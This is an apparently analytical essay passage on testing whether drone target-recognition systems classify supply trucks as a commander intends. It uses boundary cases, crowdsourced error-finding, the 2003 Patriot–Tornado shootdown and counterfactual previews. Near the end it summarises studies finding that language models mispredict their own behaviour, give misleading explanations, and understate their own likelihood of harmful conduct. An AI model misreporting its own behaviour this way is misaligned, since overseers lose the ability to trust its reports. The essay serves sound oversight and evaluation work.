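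In a separate test, SAM 3 chose one of 30 labels for each aerial scene. Using its combined score, it labelled 93 percent of the parking lots correctly, but none of the 240 churches and none of the 300 schools. Dabaja and Celik suggested that the model had learned the word "church" from pictures of steeples and façades, which are not visible in overhead images, though they did not examine the model's internals to confirm this. SAM 3 is a general-purpose model, and a military recogniser trained on overhead imagery might do far better. An exemplar query would be an easy way to find out, because errors on this scale would be obvious from the first screen.

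One example is ambiguous, so a commander who points at a lorry instead of naming it may not define the category clearly, despite the large gain from marking one object. Carion and colleagues noted that someone who points at a dog may want all dogs, or only dogs of that breed or colour. On their benchmark, an example alone did worse than words alone, and they recommended using both. A picture of an army lorry with the words "supply truck" is clearer than either alone, though it still leaves unclear whether the canvas cover matters.

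SAM 3 also accepts corrections. In a simulation, Carion and colleagues started from a phrase and added examples one at a time, marking missed objects as "in" and wrongly included ones as "out". Three corrections raised the score by 21.6 points. A commander could mark the disagreements from an exemplar query in the same way, but each correction changes the system category, so the staff would have to run the query again. Some corrections would also make the category worse. If the commander marked the hired lorry full of shells as "in", the system would probably start to include identical lorries full of flour.

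Newer versions still have these limits. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) describes a March 2026 update that made video processing faster. According to the same page, SAM 3 struggles with specialised terms in unfamiliar imagery unless someone retrains it on a few labelled examples, and it does not support long descriptions. "Military supply truck" is short enough to use as a prompt, but "any lorry carrying ammunition, fuel or food to enemy units" is too long.

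### What people learn from examples

After seeing twelve lorries, the commander still has to predict what the drones will do with the next hundred. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of prediction with 631 people and an image classifier in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. In each of about 150 trials, participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which the classifier had chosen. They received no feedback on their guesses. The researchers arranged for the classifier to be wrong in two thirds of the trials.

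People mostly expected the classifier to label images as they would, a habit that Yang and colleagues called belief projection. Without any help, participants predicted 85.3 percent of its right answers but only 32.5 percent of its errors. Another group saw four examples chosen to be helpful, two for each label, along with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. That group predicted more of the errors (44.0 percent) but fewer of the right answers (78.9 percent).

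These percentages measure how well people predict answers they have not seen, so they do not show how often someone would overlook a mismatch on the screen. A commander who has marked the relief lorry "out" and then sees the system's "in" beside it has nothing to predict. The experiment is relevant to the next step, when the commander uses the twelve lorries to judge how the system will classify the others. Even with help, participants failed to predict more than half of the errors.

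The saliency maps seem to have produced the gain on errors. Across the whole experiment, examples made no significant difference, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Participants predicted the classifier's answers better with helpful examples than with random ones, but only when the classifier was right. These results are discouraging for a query that relies only on examples. But the examples in the experiment illustrated the two labels. Nobody had picked them to expose the classifier's mistakes, whereas the staff picked half of the accepted lorries in the valley to expose mistakes.

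The help raised prediction accuracy by about 11.5 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, but lowered it by 6.4 points when the classifier was right. If those figures held for other classifiers, the help would improve prediction overall only where the classifier was wrong more than about 36 percent of the time. A commander might accept that trade-off even with a much more accurate classifier, since failing to foresee a strike on a relief lorry is worse than worrying about one that never happens.

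Belief projection was stronger when people knew the subject, and participants were worse at predicting the classifier's errors the more familiar the two labels were. If the same is true of soldiers, a logistics officer who can easily tell an army lorry from a relief lorry may be especially slow to expect a machine to confuse them.

Examples can also make an error look slightly more reasonable. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments in which 349 people saw handwritten digits with a classifier's answers and rated how correct each answer was from 1 to 5. Some also saw the three training images that best explained the answer, while the others saw unrelated digits. For a 6 that the classifier had read as a 0, the explanatory examples might be three 0s that looked like 6s. These examples raised the average rating of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first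 experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second, but had no reliable effect on the ratings of right answers.

These are small shifts near the bottom of the scale, and people clearly still knew the answers were wrong. But anyone can recognise a 6, while a commander may be less sure about a muddy lorry seen from 500 metres up. If the screen shows a farmer's old lorry next to three army lorries of the same model, the system's mistake becomes easy to understand, and the commander may be more willing to accept it. This is another reason to get the commander's answer first.

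*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) examined how people judge a set of examples as a whole. Thirty-three participants rated what they believed was an AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or safe, though Müller had made all the material by hand. Each classification came with a set of image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised in the scene. For a scene of children playing football beside a track, the snippets might show the same thing, children playing various games beside a track, or children playing football away from any track.

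Participants readily penalised snippets that got the position relative to the track wrong, the most important feature. They also gave lower ratings when the snippets varied only in what people were doing, about as low as when the snippets consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected participants to take this variety as a sign that the AI had grasped the general idea.

Every snippet showed the position of the track, but a lorry's load is usually hidden, so a commander can't be expected to catch errors about it as easily. The dislike of harmless variety is also a problem, because a good exemplar query produces varied examples. Twelve near-identical army lorries would look more impressive than a mixture of tankers, uncovered lorries and lorries under repair, even if the commander would count every vehicle in the mixture as part of the category. The staff should therefore record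 a verdict on each lorry rather than ask the commander how good the examples look overall.

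## Testing the system on boundary cases

In an exemplar query, the recogniser's own output largely determines which lorries the commander sees, whereas a person chooses boundary cases because the commander and the drones are likely to disagree about them. They are unlikely to disagree about a marked army lorry carrying shells to the front, which is a typical supply truck. An army lorry driving home empty is a boundary case because it resembles a supply truck in every other way but carries no supplies.

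The boundary cases to search for are those the order doesn't settle and those that score near the drones' threshold. The order doesn't settle whether the empty lorry counts, so the commander hesitates, but the drones may score it 0.95 because it looks like any other army lorry. The commander immediately counts the uncovered ration lorry from the exemplar query, but it scores 0.66, just below the threshold of 0.7. Staff who search for only one kind of case will miss most of the other.

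Searching near both boundaries will still miss cases where the commander and the recogniser confidently disagree. The commander would count the hired lorry full of shells without hesitation, but the recogniser gave it 0.08, so it is close to neither boundary. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives a simple example of how this happens, in which a classifier trained on light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs confidently labels a light-furred dog as a cat. A person would recognise the dog without hesitation, and the classifier's score doesn't indicate the error. Researchers call such confident errors *unknown unknowns*. They aren't strictly boundary cases, but a set of boundary cases should include some, and several of the usual ways of choosing cases will not find them.

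### Where the cases come from

Staff officers and lawyers can invent cases using knowledge that the classifier's data lacks, such as a rumour that the enemy has started hiring bakery vans. A lawyer might think of an army lorry carrying wounded soldiers, which a logistics officer could easily forget. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, the computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis described a similar approach to financial misconduct. The data already contained the past cases, so his team asked independent analysts to come up with kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet. The drawback is that people tend to invent cases that would confuse people, and the classifier may get quite different cases wrong.

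Cases from past incidents are hard to dismiss as far-fetched, but there are few of them and they may involve older equipment. A classifier's errors in earlier tests provide more cases. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to sort such errors into themes automatically. Their software turns each test image into a list of numbers and subtracts the average for that type of vehicle, so that what remains mostly describes the surroundings. It then groups similar images, and a language model describes each group in five words. If a group contained many errors and its description included the word "snow", staff would know to include a lorry in snow among the boundary cases.

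Alblas and colleagues' results with one classifier show why testing on boundary cases is needed. They tested it on 289 pictures of vehicles from three Ukrainian videos, and it was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third. They attributed the differences to video quality, but the descriptions of the military groups also overlapped, and they concluded that the method was not ready to run without people.

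Selecting cases by low confidence takes almost no effort. Software sorts yesterday's footage by how close each lorry's score is to the threshold and displays the closest. These lorries show where the cut-off falls in practice and are often useful for retraining. But the search misses high-confidence errors such as the hired lorry because, as Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* points out, nobody checks a picture that the model classified with high confidence.

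Another method is to run several recognisers on the same footage and pick the vehicles on which they disagree. This can expose a confident error in one recogniser if the others don't share it, but they often will. Recognisers trained on the same folder of army lorries would probably all reject the hired one. A recogniser trained on different photographs, or one that used heat instead of visible light, would be a better check.

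### Look-alikes in target recognition

Engineers who build automatic target recognition, software that identifies vehicles in sensor data, have long tested it on look-alikes. The best-known public data set, MSTAR, contains radar images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. It also has separate "confuser" images, which *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) used to test whether a recogniser rejects vehicles not on its list.

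A look-alike has to resemble the target in the sensor data, but not necessarily to a person. The MSTAR vehicles are easy to tell apart in photographs taken from the ground, but *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) reports that many look very similar in radar images taken from the air. A staff officer working from ground photographs would therefore choose the wrong look-alikes for a radar. The best way to choose them is to search the sensor's own images for vehicles that resemble the target.

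A recogniser may respond to the ground around a vehicle rather than to the vehicle itself. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicles in the MSTAR images, then trained and tested a network on what was left. By learning which ground went with which vehicle, the network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, 15 of them trucks, accuracy was 63.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing.

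That shortcut fails when the ground changes. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes from the newer set and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8 percent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent on the new ones. A network given only the vehicles reached 30.8 percent on the new scenes.

Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It averaged 57 percent when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, and 26 percent when it differed by 45. In another test, the training images included the new angle for all but a few vehicle types. The network classified most images of those few as types it had been trained on from that angle. A recogniser trained on overhead images of army lorries but not of bread vans might likewise mistake a bread van in the valley for an army lorry.

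These results come from radar, whereas the drones in the valley use cameras. Shaya's network also had a harder task than the commander's drones, because it had to name the exact type of vehicle. Confusing two models of lorry counted as an error, though it might not matter to someone looking for supply trucks. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the drones would make mistakes, but they still give testers reason to vary the background and the angle as well as the vehicle. A bread van photographed from the ground in a car park is a much weaker test than the same van seen from 500 metres up beside a row of army tents.

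### Who finds the errors

The best-known comparison of ways to find confident errors comes from a system that checked web pages for hate speech and pornography so that advertisers could avoid them. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) explains that less than 0.1 percent of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of hateful pages and 95 percent of harmless ones, someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

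Attenberg and colleagues instead made a game in which they paid people online to find pages that the classifier got wrong. The first version worked badly because players waited minutes or hours for their results. When the software began to show the classifier's answer immediately, players mostly sent in harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easier to find and less important than harmful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the game into one task for each kind of error and paid more, up to 50 cents, for errors the classifier had made more confidently. Trusted reviewers decided whether the player or the classifier was right.

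For comparison, reviewers checked a random sample of pages spread evenly across the classifier's range of confidence. They found errors in 16 percent of the pages in the pornography test and 9 percent in the hate speech test. Among the pages that players submitted, the error rates were more than 25 percent and 27 percent. The classifier had been fully confident in about a quarter of the errors that players found, while most errors in the random sample were near the threshold.

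The comparison favors the players because they could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page. Their percentage leaves out every page they tried and discarded, while the reviewers' percentage includes every page they looked at. Attenberg and colleagues also did not report how long either group took to find an error, which a commander with an hour to spare would want to know. The difference in the kinds of error found is more convincing than the difference in percentages. A model trained on the errors from one search was of little use on the errors from the other, so the two methods had found different weaknesses. The errors the players found also followed patterns that a model could learn, which suggests that they were not just isolated oddities.

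For the supply trucks, this suggests giving a few officers access to the recogniser and asking them to fool it. They should look for over-inclusions and under-inclusions separately, because otherwise they will report whichever kind is easier to find. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) proposes a starting point. Software produces simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident answers, and people then look for cases that break them. If the rule were "canvas cover and six wheels means supply truck", an officer might quickly think of a travelling circus whose trucks fit the same description.

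Some of the errors found this way would be unsurprising. If a classifier says it is 90 percent sure about each of ten lorries, it should be expected to get about one wrong. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) introduced a measure that compares the number of errors found with the number expected from the classifier's stated confidence. Four errors among those ten would be four times the expected number, which would indicate a problem with the classifier. The comparison only makes sense if the scores are meant as probabilities, and many classifiers' scores are not.

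Language models can also look for difficult cases. *Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool for researchers who classify texts using written definitions. A language model labels 500 to 1,000 texts, rates its confidence in each label and explains why the uncertain ones are difficult. The software groups similar difficulties, and another model drafts a rule for each group. The researcher can accept, edit or ignore each rule.

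Ten people, five of them co-authors of the paper, each tried the tool for about 45 minutes. Nine said it might help them find edge cases they hadn't known about, but four worried that it was missing some. In a separate check, three participants looked at 41 examples and judged that the tool had described 33 of them well. They often decided in less than five seconds whether a description fitted an example.

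Co-DETECT finds ambiguity in the written definition. If the staff gave it the commander's definition of a supply truck and a few hundred written descriptions of vehicles, it might well flag empty lorries, or lorries carrying both flour and shells. That would help the staff fill in the answer key, but it would reveal nothing about the drones, because the process doesn't use their recogniser.

Once somebody has found a boundary case, a language model can try to explain it. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked 27 software professionals to rate such explanations and interviewed six of them. Each explanation accompanied a pair of similar inputs to a simple program. For example, a program that checks email addresses accepts "a.b@example.com" but rejects the same address with two dots in a row. Of the ratings, 63.5 percent were favourable and 17 percent were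 unfavourable.

One explanation wrongly described the year in the program's output as growing from three digits to four, although participants could see on the screen that both years had four digits ("0199" and "0200"). Participants still gave it a median correctness rating of 3 out of 5, the neutral point. If software professionals can be that lenient about an error visible on the screen, a commander may not notice when a language model gives the wrong reason for a drone's decision about a lorry. The study measured what participants thought of the explanations, not whether the explanations improved their understanding of the programs.

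The interviews were more useful for designing probes. Participants wanted more examples on each side of a boundary, and one warned that people might look only at what the software had explained. It would therefore be better to show the commander several similar lorries, some accepted and some rejected, than one lorry with a paragraph about it.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry's findings, the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, and the battery's crew fired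 in self-defence.

The system identified these missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including failure to answer an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, an electronic challenge to which friendly aircraft reply with a code. The engineers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and the system received no IFF reply. The board considered the criteria far too broad and thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

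A test with a friendly aircraft that was beginning its descent to Ali Al Salem and not answering the IFF signal would have exposed the over-inclusion. The board concluded that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the classification, so the system would have passed a test with a working IFF. It might also have passed a test with an unresponsive aircraft in level flight, since the descent fitted the profile. Staff who changed only one condition at a time could therefore have missed the problem.

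It is less clear who would have thought of this case. The crew had trained mainly on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. A missile specialist asked for difficult cases would probably have suggested unusual missiles. The people who wrote the return procedures knew that aircraft would descend towards the base, and there were also procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed. But the return procedures did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries. The necessary knowledge was spread across several offices, and the board recommended closer co-ordination between those who planned the use of the airspace and those who operated in it.

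Searching for low-confidence cases would probably not have helped, because the summary describes criteria that a track either meets or doesn't, and the Tornado met all of them.

The combination of a descending friendly aircraft and failed identification equipment is much easier to pick out in hindsight. If the staff had listed ten ways in which a friendly flight might look unusual, they would have had 45 pairs and 120 combinations of three to consider, with nothing to mark out the pair that mattered. But both conditions were ordinary, since every returning aircraft has to descend and equipment fails. The staff could have found the combination by taking their own side's routine traffic and removing the signal that the system uses to recognise it. This rule is easier to think of after reading an accident report, so it deserves less credit than a prediction would, but testers can apply it to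 other systems without knowing how those systems will fail.

The criteria were one of eight contributory factors the board named. The rules of engagement were not strict enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. Firing doctrine and training encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery was operating on its own and the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The crew had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board also blamed a fault in the Tornado's own IFF that its crew didn't know about, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions on flying without IFF. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

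A probe before the war could have shown how broad the criteria were, but it would not have repaired the Tornado or delivered the radios. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. A probe for a system like this therefore has to replay the whole descent, since a snapshot of a single moment could have shown the correct classification and missed the error.

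In The Register's *Patriot missile*, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of the Patriot, doubted the official account. He said the battery's data recorder had apparently not been running, so nobody could be sure that the Tornado's IFF had failed or that the battery had challenged it properly. He also asked how the software could mistake a subsonic aircraft for a missile that flies at twice the speed of sound. If he was right about the speeds, a test with any slow aircraft might have exposed the problem, even without an unusual combination of conditions.

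The same article quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, as saying that the screens sometimes showed American aircraft as incoming ballistic missiles. If false alarms like these came before the shootdown, a log of them would have been a better source of probes than invented examples.

### Eight vehicles

The following boundary cases for the valley draw on several of the sources above. The commander would again answer blind, knowing the facts about each vehicle.

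| Vehicle | Where the case comes from | Commander's answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army lorry driving home empty | Staff officer | Undecided | Whether the order covers a supply truck with no supplies |
| White hired van carrying shells to an enemy battery | Intelligence officer | In | Whether the system confidently leaves out a vehicle because it looks civilian |
| Covered army lorry carrying wounded soldiers | Lawyer | Out | Whether the system can separate two uses of the same vehicle |
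| Relief lorry in drab paint with mud over its emblem | Past incident (the Tornado) | Out | Whether the system still leaves out protected traffic when the identifying signal is missing |
| Uncovered army lorry carrying rations, score 0.66 | Low confidence | In | Where the threshold falls among real supply trucks |
| Army fuel tanker half hidden by trees | Disagreement between two recognisers | In | Whether the system recognises a target it can only partly see |
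| Civilian milk tanker | Look-alike | Out | Whether the system rejects a type of vehicle that was not in its training photographs |
| Farmer's flatbed lorry parked in an army depot, loaded with hay | Look-alike, with a misleading background | Out | Whether the system responds to the vehicle or to its surroundings |

The commander hesitates over only one of these vehicles, and the staff know that only one has a score near the threshold. The system could be confidently wrong about several of the others. A set containing only vehicles that people find difficult would have been variations on the first row, such as half-empty lorries or lorries whose drivers have stopped for lunch. Those cases are useful for clarifying the order, but the staff would learn little about the drones from them.

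The answer on the empty lorry can't be wrong until the commander has ruled on it. If the drones leave out the white van, more training on similar pictures won't help, because the camera can't see the shells. If they include the milk tanker, training on pictures of milk tankers might help. The test pictures should all be taken from the height and angle at which the drones will fly. Otherwise, a failure on the fuel tanker could be due to the angle rather than the trees.

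The lorry in the depot is the hardest case to interpret. If the drones include it, the cause might be the depot or the shape of the lorry. A picture of the same lorry on an open road would help show which.

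## Previewing how a changed case would be classified

The staff can test whether the drones are responding to the farmer's flatbed or to the army depot around it by replacing the depot in the picture with open road and running the recogniser again. If the classification changes from "in" to "out", the depot affected it. This comparison is a counterfactual preview, and the commander sees both classifications.

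The commander can choose the change, or software can search for the smallest one that alters the answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define the result of such a search as

x′ = arg min d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where x is the original case, d is the distance between two cases, and f is the classifier (not the truth, as in the earlier diagram of two boundaries). For a lorry that the drones include, x′ is the most similar lorry that scores below 0.7.

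A counterfactual is *valid* if the classification changes, *minimal* if no smaller change would do, and *plausible* if the changed case could exist. If the staff remove a lorry's cover, paint the lorry white and add a relief emblem, the classification may well change, but the commander won't learn which alteration mattered. Software produces implausible counterfactuals when it ignores how features depend on one another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of advising someone to get a higher degree and become younger. Their software lets the user set which features may change and by how much, and they propose discarding results that break known rules of cause and effect.

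Someone also has to choose the distance d, because paint and load height have no common unit. Mothilal and colleagues count any change in a non-numerical feature, such as paint going from green to white, as 1, and divide a change in a number by how much that number usually varies. A commander might care more about how easily the change happens on the road. A driver can take off a canvas cover in a few minutes, so the drones will probably meet uncovered lorries.

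### Three changes to one lorry

The staff start with a drone photograph of a green, covered army lorry taking shells to the front. They plan to repaint the lorry, remove its cover and add a relief emblem. The commander classifies each version before the recogniser runs. The scores in this example are invented.

| Version | Score | System's answer | Commander's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
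| As photographed | 0.94 | In | In | Agreement |
| Repainted white | 0.73 | In | In | Agreement |
| Cover removed | 0.68 | Out | In | Under-inclusion |
| Emblem added; the army is still carrying shells | 0.92 | In | In | Agreement |
| Emblem added; a relief agency is now carrying food | 0.92 | In | Out | Over-inclusion |
| Repainted white with emblem; a relief agency is now carrying food | 0.41 | Out | Out | Agreement |

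The exemplar query had already shown that the drones left out an uncovered ration lorry. Because the preview changed only the cover, it indicates that the missing cover was probably the reason.

The emblem needs two rows because the edited picture could show either a real relief lorry or an army lorry on which the emblem is misused. The recogniser can't tell them apart, so it must misclassify one of them.

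The last row shows why previewing single changes isn't always enough. White paint lowers the score by 0.21 and the emblem lowers it by 0.02, but together they lower it by 0.53, perhaps because every relief lorry in the training photographs was white. The emblem therefore has a large effect on white lorries and little effect on green ones. A commander who previewed only the emblem on a green lorry would wrongly conclude that it offers no protection, and one who previewed only a white relief lorry would wrongly conclude that it protects lorries of any colour.

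### Running the change or asking about it

The scores in the table came from running each picture through the software that will fly the mission. Mothilal and colleagues point out that such counterfactuals are always accurate about the model because they are its own outputs. Another method is to ask a language model, "Would you still engage this lorry if it had no cover?" This takes only seconds and requires no edited picture, but the answer is only a prediction of what a classifier would do.

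*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models make such predictions about themselves. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, used tabular data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 (from age and education), whether a house cost more than $1.5 million (from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors), and whether someone had heart disease (from four personal and medical facts). Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers had every model classify all of them to find exactly where its decision boundary lay. They then asked each model to alter a case so that its own answer would flip, and tested the altered case in a fresh conversation.

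When the models were free to make any change, they nearly always flipped the answer but changed the case much more than necessary. On the income task, 97.1 percent of the changes flipped the answer. Changes proposed by o3 did so every time on all three tasks, but on average they overshot the nearest case that would have worked by 16 to 50 percent of the data's full range. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one it would price above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the data set 46 percent of the time.

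When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97.1 to 36.3 percent, with wide variation between models. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9 percent of the answers were the smallest working change.

In a separate test, o3, the strongest model, picked the nearest of four cases correctly in all 1,000 trials, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its failures. When the task was reworded 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91.4 percent of the failed changes still failed under every wording, so the boundary wasn't simply unstable. The researchers also read 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer.

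These tasks had two to four features, and a photograph of a lorry has far more. If a commander asked a language model for the smallest change that would make the drones exclude a lorry, the model would probably give either a useless answer ("if it were a white van with a relief emblem") or a specific but wrong one ("if it were painted white"). The specific answer is more dangerous because it sounds reliable.

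### Do newer models do better?

Kalyvas and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, though on models no newer than those in the 2025 study. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to make small edits to film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. This result is more encouraging than that of the 2025 study, which found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance.

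Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the model name the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and closer to what people considered important, but they tended to change the model's answer less often. So staff who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether newer models' explanations of their answers help predict how they will answer similar questions. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and five other models made the predictions, with and without the explanations. The explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 percent of the prediction errors, depending on the model. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had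 to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

The results are worse when a model has to forecast its own conduct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between forecast and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but they did about as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general". The models also forecast harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. None of the tests involved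 choosing targets, but a system with a similar bias might understate the risk when asked whether it would ever strike a relief lorry.

The studies disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues' 2026 study found that a model's own explanation helped predictors more than one from another model that had given the same answer. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage in forecasts. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also found none when they trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Training helped considerably, but a different model trained on the same records predicted the changes just as well.

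The disagreement matters little for the drones, because the staff can run the recogniser. Karvonen and colleagues likewise say that predicting the result of their own task isn't useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model can run the changed case. In one of their experiments, the model Gemma misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two parameters, it made the error once in 30. They repeated each version because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An image recogniser normally gives one score per picture, but if a language model helps to interpret the commander's order, the staff should run each version several times and compare the rates.

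### What people learn from the display

The drones will encounter many lorries that nobody has previewed, and people tend to expect a classifier to label things as they would (the belief projection described earlier). A preview is more valuable if it also helps the commander predict how the drones will classify those lorries.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates and two kinds of classifier, one for film reviews and one for incomes. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case, the classifier's answer and an edited version of the case, and predicted the classifier's answer for the edited version. They then repeated the predictions with an explanation of the original answer. The study compared five kinds of explanation. One was a path across the boundary, which changed the case step by step until the answer flipped and showed how strongly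 the classifier favoured its answer at each point.

Students were right about 63 percent of the time without explanations. The paths raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which could easily have been chance (p = .67), but the estimate is rough. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −9 to +14 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful gain. Prototypes, which showed the stored example most similar to the case, raised accuracy by 9.5 points (p = .03). That estimate is also rough, with a 95 percent interval from about +1 to +18 points.

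The result for prototypes also calls for some caution. Of the 20 comparisons Hase and Bansal reported, two had p below .05, and chance alone would produce about one. The prototypes also came from a classifier built to compare cases with stored examples, so the staff could not simply add them to the drones' existing recogniser.

Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reason for an answer, but the ratings did not predict whether they then got the edited case right. A commander who calls a preview helpful may therefore be no better at predicting what the drones will do. A better check would be to have the commander predict a few new cases and then run them.

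Written explanations did better in Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* People and language models both predicted a model's answers to changed questions more accurately after reading its explanation. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers changed the question, and a stronger predictor gained about half as much as a weaker one. The explanations people read came from GPT-4, an old model, and concerned general-knowledge questions, not pictures.

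Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues studied a display much closer to the supply-truck preview in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025). They gave 24 people mock-ups of a program that identifies birds, and some of the mock-ups let people edit the picture. Six menus each offered two versions of a body part, such as a red or a blue wing, and the program's answer and explanation updated after each edit. Twenty participants found editing useful for understanding how the program reached its answers. Half found it overwhelming, and 11 had trouble separating the effects of different edits. In 61 of the 72 trials with editing, people mostly made one change at a time and undid it before trying another.

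Panigrahi and colleagues suggested allowing only one edit at a time. That would suit most of the changes to the lorry, but it would hide the combined effect of white paint and the emblem. The staff could show single changes first, then a few chosen pairs as separate items. The study did not test whether editing helped people predict what the program would do. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between displays.

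Panigrahi and colleagues also warned that users might keep editing until the program appeared to confirm what they already believed. A commander who expects the drones to respect relief emblems could try several pictures and stop when the white lorry seems to confirm it. The staff can prevent this by choosing the changes in advance and reporting every result.

### Pictures no camera would take

Edited cases can be unrealistic even when each change seems reasonable. Hase and Bansal's software turned "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" into "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which no reviewer would write. They kept such sentences because a classifier will still label them, and they wanted to cover all its possible behaviour. The commander is interested only in what the drones will do with lorries they could actually meet.

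Whoever edits a canvas cover out of a photograph has to invent what was underneath, including the frame, the load and their shadows. If the score falls, the recogniser may be responding to the missing cover or to a badly drawn shadow. One check is to make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the cover with another of the same colour. If the score still falls, the editing itself is affecting the result. A drone that also uses a heat sensor presents a further problem, because repainting an object in the ordinary photograph leaves the heat image unchanged, while real paint might alter it.

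Mayne and colleagues (2026) avoided invented cases by pairing real records that differed in no more than two features. The staff could likewise search the valley footage for two lorries of the same model, one covered and one not. The sensor data would be genuine, but the lorries might also differ in mud, light or angle, any of which could explain a difference in score. An edited picture isolates the effect of the cover better than a real pair does, but is weaker evidence of what the sensor will record. If both methods give the same result, the commander can be more confident in it. Removing the cover from a real lorry and flying a drone over it would be better still, if the staff have a lorry and the time.

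### Changes that leave the picture as it was

A change of load, owner or destination may leave the picture unchanged, as with the haulier's two white vans. If the staff replace the shells under a closed cover with flour, the preview still shows "in". A language model given the same change in words might reply that it would leave the lorry alone because flour for a market isn't a military supply. That reply fits the commander's definition, but the drones would still classify the lorry as "in".

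The display should mark such changes "not visible to the sensor", because "no change" alone could suggest that the system had taken the new load into account. If the staff made a crew's surrender visible, for instance by adding a white flag, they would be testing only whether the system recognises flags.

### Between the preview and the mission

An unchanged recogniser given the same data should give the same answer in the valley as it did at headquarters. Small differences can change that answer. Headquarters may use a sharp still where the drone uses compressed video, or an engineer may adjust the threshold after the preview. Retraining can also change answers that nobody meant to change. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour to improve their predictions of it, that behaviour changed. Any update to the recogniser is therefore a reason to run the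 previews again.

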